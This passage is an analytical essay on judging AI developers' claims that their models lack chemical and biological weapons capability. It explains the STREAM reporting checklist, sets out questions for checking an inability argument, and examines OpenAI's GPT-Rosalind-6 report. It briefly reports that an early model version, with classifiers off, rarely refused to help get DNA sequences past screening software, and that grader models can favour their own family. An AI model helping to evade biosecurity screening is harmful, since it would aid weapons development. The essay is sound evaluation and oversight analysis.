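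METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was incapable of such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR later updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for Anthropic's planned revisions to the section, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

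Anthropic's ChemBio verdicts could have similar problems, since they also depend on the opinions of a few people. For example, one of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 0. If that 0 had really been a missing answer, the average rating would have been 3 instead of 2. There is no sign that this happened, but a reviewer would have needed the original rating sheets, not just the published report, to detect it.

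A reviewer of a weapons verdict would also find it harder to rely on other evidence in the way METR did. Users of a model that had automated a whole field of research would probably have told people about it, but a secret weapons programme that had used a model in place of a specialist it lacked would not. A lack of public reports would therefore be much less reassuring.

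## How can a reader judge whether a published justification is adequate?

Most readers won't see the unpublished evidence behind a verdict, so they have to judge the model report as it stands. They need to decide whether the developer disclosed enough for an outsider to follow its argument, and whether that argument is sound. How much a developer discloses doesn't determine how sound its argument is. STREAM, a published checklist, covers disclosure, but readers need other questions to judge the argument.

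### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) because developers varied so much in what they disclosed about their tests. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had made for reading companies' reports on weapons-related tests. Three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a near-final version on two real model reports, which helped identify unclear wording.

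The criteria are meant to be impossible for a developer to meet with vague text. For example, one criterion is whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer has to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | What each test measures and for which threat model; which scores would rule the capability in or out; an example question and answer |
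| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and the quality of the answer key; for open-ended tests, who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active at the time, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
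| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how the testers got their best performance; or why there is no human baseline and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would falsify it; forecasts; time allowed for review; disagreements |

The three criteria on automated grading don't apply to a test with human graders, and the two on alternatives to a human baseline don't apply to a test that has one. So usually no more than 23 criteria apply to any one test. A reader can apply the five criteria on interpretation once to the whole report.

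For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for giving a required minimum of information, a full point for also giving specified further details, and nothing otherwise. If the developer wrote its own answer key, it must give the writers' qualifications and affiliation to get half a point, and also say whether anyone checked their work to get a full point. In an example of a good answer, two microbiologists with PhDs wrote the grading rubric, two others checked it independently, and the team threw out five questions on which they disagreed.

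If a language model graded the answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Earlier research found that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and give them higher marks. If a developer used a grader from the same family as the tested model, this bias would overstate the model's capability, which is safer than understating it when the developer claims the model is weak.

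Only information in the model report counts toward its grade. Even if a benchmark's creators have published experts' scores, a developer gets no credit for a human baseline unless it repeats those scores in its report. This rule is meant to give readers all the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss anything important. But it disadvantages companies that spread their argument over several documents, as Anthropic does with its risk reports and Google DeepMind with its separate framework reports. A low grade for one document therefore doesn't show that the company kept the missing details secret.

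Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points only if they confirm in the model report that they shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about them. A developer can also redact part of an example question, so that readers learn how demanding the test was without learning anything useful for an attack. One sample redaction hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but still shows roughly how long the removed passages were and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test.

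### The criteria closest to the verdict

Many of the 28 criteria help a reader decide whether to trust a score. Six of the 28, the one on rule-out and rule-in scores and the five on interpretation, cover how the developer got from scores to a verdict.

To earn half a point for rule-out scores, the developer must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. If the test isn't central to the verdict, saying so is enough. Otherwise, the developer earns the full point by giving the score ranges, briefly justifying them and saying whether it set them before running the test. It should also mention any disagreement with the test's designers about what a score means. In the sample answer, the developer also volunteers its main doubt, that about 30% of the questions concern techniques most attackers probably wouldn't use.

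OpenAI's recent reports would probably do fairly well on this criterion because they give a threshold for each test, though they don't justify every threshold.

The developer also has to explain how the evidence supports its overall conclusion, not just list results and then state the conclusion. A reader can test this by taking each result in turn, imagining that it had come out the other way, and asking whether the developer's stated reasoning would still lead to the same conclusion. If it would in every case, the conclusion must depend on something the developer hasn't written down.

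A developer's falsification condition states which results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. The developer should say whether it registered the condition in advance, and readers should check that the model could have met the condition. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, the ratio that would have indicated significant risk may have been arithmetically impossible to reach.

Readers can use a developer's forecasts to judge how long they can rely on a verdict and, later, to check the developer's judgement. If a developer predicts that its models will stay under 0.50 on a test for six months, and its next model scores 0.60 after three months, readers should give its next forecast less weight. OpenAI's statement that it is beginning to prepare for crossing its Critical threshold in biology is a kind of forecast, but readers cannot check its accuracy because it includes no date or score.

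Safety teams often work to commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues included the criterion on review time because they think this pressure makes mistakes more likely. SecureBio published an unusually complete timeline for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

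OpenAI therefore had four days, including a weekend, to consider the final report. It had the preliminary findings for 18 days, though, and the early access helped. SecureBio had found that one early version, tested with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help get DNA sequences past screening software. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. If a problem like that had first appeared in the final report, four days would probably not have been enough to fix it and test the fix. SecureBio's summary did not become public until 2 December, 15 days after the release.

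Developers should also describe notable disagreements about how to interpret the results, because readers will treat a close verdict differently from a unanimous one. Anthropic partly did this for Mythos 5.1 by publishing its three chemists' conflicting ratings of how helpful the model was. But those ratings don't show whether anyone who saw all the evidence disagreed with Anthropic's verdict.

### Three reports from spring 2025

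Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, used it to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers disclosed without the checklist. The grades probably overstate what was usual in the industry, because Reed and colleagues chose comparatively detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model or said too little to compare.

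For most tests, two analysts separately graded every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed each grade, usually reached a consensus, and settled a few by majority vote. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable even with a detailed rubric, so a difference of one or two criteria between reports means little.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19.

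The companies could have improved their reports by copying each other. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues took the best grade that any of the three reports had earned on each criterion. A report that combined these grades would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria and partly meet another eight, scoring 12 out of 23, or 52%, on STREAM's points system.

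No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would falsify the conclusion. Example questions are particularly useful when a test is private. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required Claude to recall facts or to plan. One redacted question might have shown which. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for leaving out some questions, but a much weaker one for leaving out falsification conditions, which a developer can usually state as scores.

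McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can comply with it even if its tests or risk assessment are badly flawed, as long as it reports enough for readers to find the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The points system adds to this problem because every criterion counts equally. A report could meet 17 of 23 criteria, or 74%, and still miss all six that connect the scores to the verdict. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks. STREAM suggests that many of its criteria would be useful for uplift trials and expert red-teaming but wouldn't be sufficient. Those methods supply most of the evidence for Anthropic's claim that its models are below CB-2, so even a perfect STREAM grade would leave the most important part of that argument unexamined.

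### Questions about the argument itself

The questions below mostly follow the steps of an inability argument. They are in this order because a bad answer to an early question makes the later ones matter less. For instance, if the developer never tested the ability it says the model lacks, precise scores don't help.

1. What exactly is the developer claiming, and about which weapons? A careful developer names the threshold and the version of its framework, and supports the biological and chemical parts of the verdict separately. Be wary if the verdict covers both kinds of weapon but all the evidence concerns one.
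2. Which ability does the attacker need that the model lacks? The answer should be specific, and it should be something the attacker can't easily get from a colleague or from other software. A caveat that would apply to any model, such as that answering questions isn't the same as laboratory work, is a poor answer.
3. Did the model fail a test of that ability? The best evidence is a clear failure on something easier than the real task. The argument is in trouble if the model passed every relevant test and the developer's only response is that passing them isn't sufficient to cause harm.
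4. Could someone else have got a better result from the same model? Look for a version that doesn't refuse, the tools a real attacker would have, and scores that stop rising as the budget grows. A single score from the released model, with its refusals intact, says little about a determined attacker.
5. Is the gap larger than the possible error? Ideally, even the top of the confidence interval is below the threshold, with some room for improvement after release. A near miss with no interval should count as unresolved.
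6. What would have changed the verdict? A developer with a real answer fixed it before testing and says how it would combine conflicting results. If a test loses its importance only after the model passes it, the criteria are probably following the verdict.
7. What is the most awkward piece of evidence, and how does the developer deal with it? It is reassuring when the developer describes that evidence in the model report and explains why it doesn't change the conclusion. It is much less reassuring when readers have to find it in the launch announcement or an outside tester's report.
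8. Who else has examined the evidence? A named reviewer who saw the withheld material and gives an opinion on the verdict is valuable. A list of organisations that "tested the model", without their findings, is not.
9. When will the developer check again? It should give a date, or an event such as the release of a new tool. A developer that plans to look again only when it has a new model is assuming that users won't learn to do more with the current one.

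Some answers matter more than others. An inability argument fails if the developer can't name a missing ability, hasn't tested for it, or tested for it only on a weakened version of the model, even if the other answers are good. Poor answers about outside review are less damaging because the argument may still be sound, but readers have to take the developer's word for more of it. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, as METR decided about Anthropic's section on automated research.

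### OpenAI's report on GPT-Rosalind-6

GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology version of GPT-6 Astra, is a good test case for these questions. OpenAI published a report on it on 30 October 2026, the day it launched, and Infobae summarised the main results. OpenAI rates it High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical risk. Its customers are largely professional scientists, so many users have the kind of expertise that the Critical threshold assumes.

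The High rating is the easier of the two judgements to check. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High thresholds on three of four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The adjustment decided the result on the biological risk knowledge test, and readers can see why it mattered because OpenAI disclosed that the model refused 9.4% of the questions. Its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8%. GPT-Rosalind-6 is therefore less restricted than Astra but more restricted than the model it replaces, at least on this test.

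The claim that the model is below Critical needs more support. In the outline of its report, OpenAI lists the same four biological design tests it used for Astra. It had published thresholds for all four by September, so readers can check whether it kept those thresholds. Infobae gives neither the model's scores on these tests nor OpenAI's reason for concluding that the model is below Critical.

An item marked "missing" in the table appears in neither OpenAI's outline nor Infobae's article, so a reader would have to look for it in the body of the report.

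| What a reader needs | What OpenAI's outline and Infobae's article contain | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verdict | High, but not Critical | Stated |
| Evidence for High | Three of four thresholds passed after the adjustment for refusals | Stated |
| The ability that keeps the model below Critical | Four biological design tests, listed by name | Implied |
| Scores on those four tests | None | Missing |
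| Evidence about chemical weapons | Eight named tests, all biological | Verdict only asserted |
| Elicitation | For the risk knowledge test, the refusal rate, the number of attempts (32) and how OpenAI combined them | Stated for one test |
| What would have changed the verdict | A threshold of 80% on the risk knowledge test, but no rule for combining results | Partly stated |
| Limits of the evidence | A warning that the tests measure specific abilities and aren't a complete examination of the model's capacity for harm | Stated |
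| Disagreements and time allowed for review | None | Missing |

Astra's results fill part of the gap because the two models have the same weights. Astra's low scores on the design tests are therefore also evidence about GPT-Rosalind-6, unless refusals caused them. Refusals probably didn't cause the low score on the SHP2 protein test, since a version of Astra that didn't refuse scored no higher.

GPT-Rosalind-6's scores on the other three tests would extend this check. Scores close to Astra's on all three would be consistent with refusals having had little effect, and would strengthen OpenAI's case that both models are below Critical. A much higher score on any of them would suggest that refusals had hidden some of Astra's ability, and would weaken that case.

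The model's success at useful science is probably the hardest evidence for OpenAI to explain. Compared with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in analysing genomic data, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists. These are OpenAI's own results, with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and the genomics test used a different set-up from the product. Even so, customers will probably find the new model considerably more helpful. OpenAI needs to explain why this help wouldn't also let an expert make progress on a novel weapon. The four design tests partly answer this, because they suggest that the model is weak at predicting the effects of changes to biological molecules and organisms. But they don't cover an expert who gets those predictions from specialised software.

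The evidence is thinnest for chemical weapons. OpenAI measured a large gain in medicinal chemistry but lists no chemical test among its tests for dangerous capabilities. Designing medicines and making weapons take different skills, but the skills are close enough that a reader should expect some explanation for the lack of a chemical test. Unless the text of the report gives separate evidence on chemical weapons, OpenAI's conclusion about them is an extrapolation from biology.

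Readers should also leave the access rules out of this judgement, because they are safeguards and can't support the claim that the model is below Critical. To get the model, an organisation has to show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over who uses it. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments or other important decisions.

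The exact wording of the verdict also matters. In its report on the predecessor, OpenAI wrote that the test results met its threshold for High "while falling below the threshold for Critical". Read literally, this claim is only about test results, so it is easier to defend than the claim that the model couldn't enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat.

For GPT-Rosalind-6, the evidence in the table supports the High rating well. Together with Astra's results, it also supports a modest version of the other claim, that the model is weak at the kinds of biological prediction OpenAI tested. It doesn't show that the model couldn't enable an expert to develop a novel biological weapon, which is the stronger claim, and it barely supports the chemical part of the verdict.

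A mistake here might do somewhat less damage than with other models, because OpenAI already treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be more worried about GPT-6.2's biological rating if that model were not also rated Critical for cybersecurity. Strong protection against theft of the weights helps with both risks. But limits on hacking requests would not stop a scientist at an approved laboratory from asking the model dangerous questions about biology.
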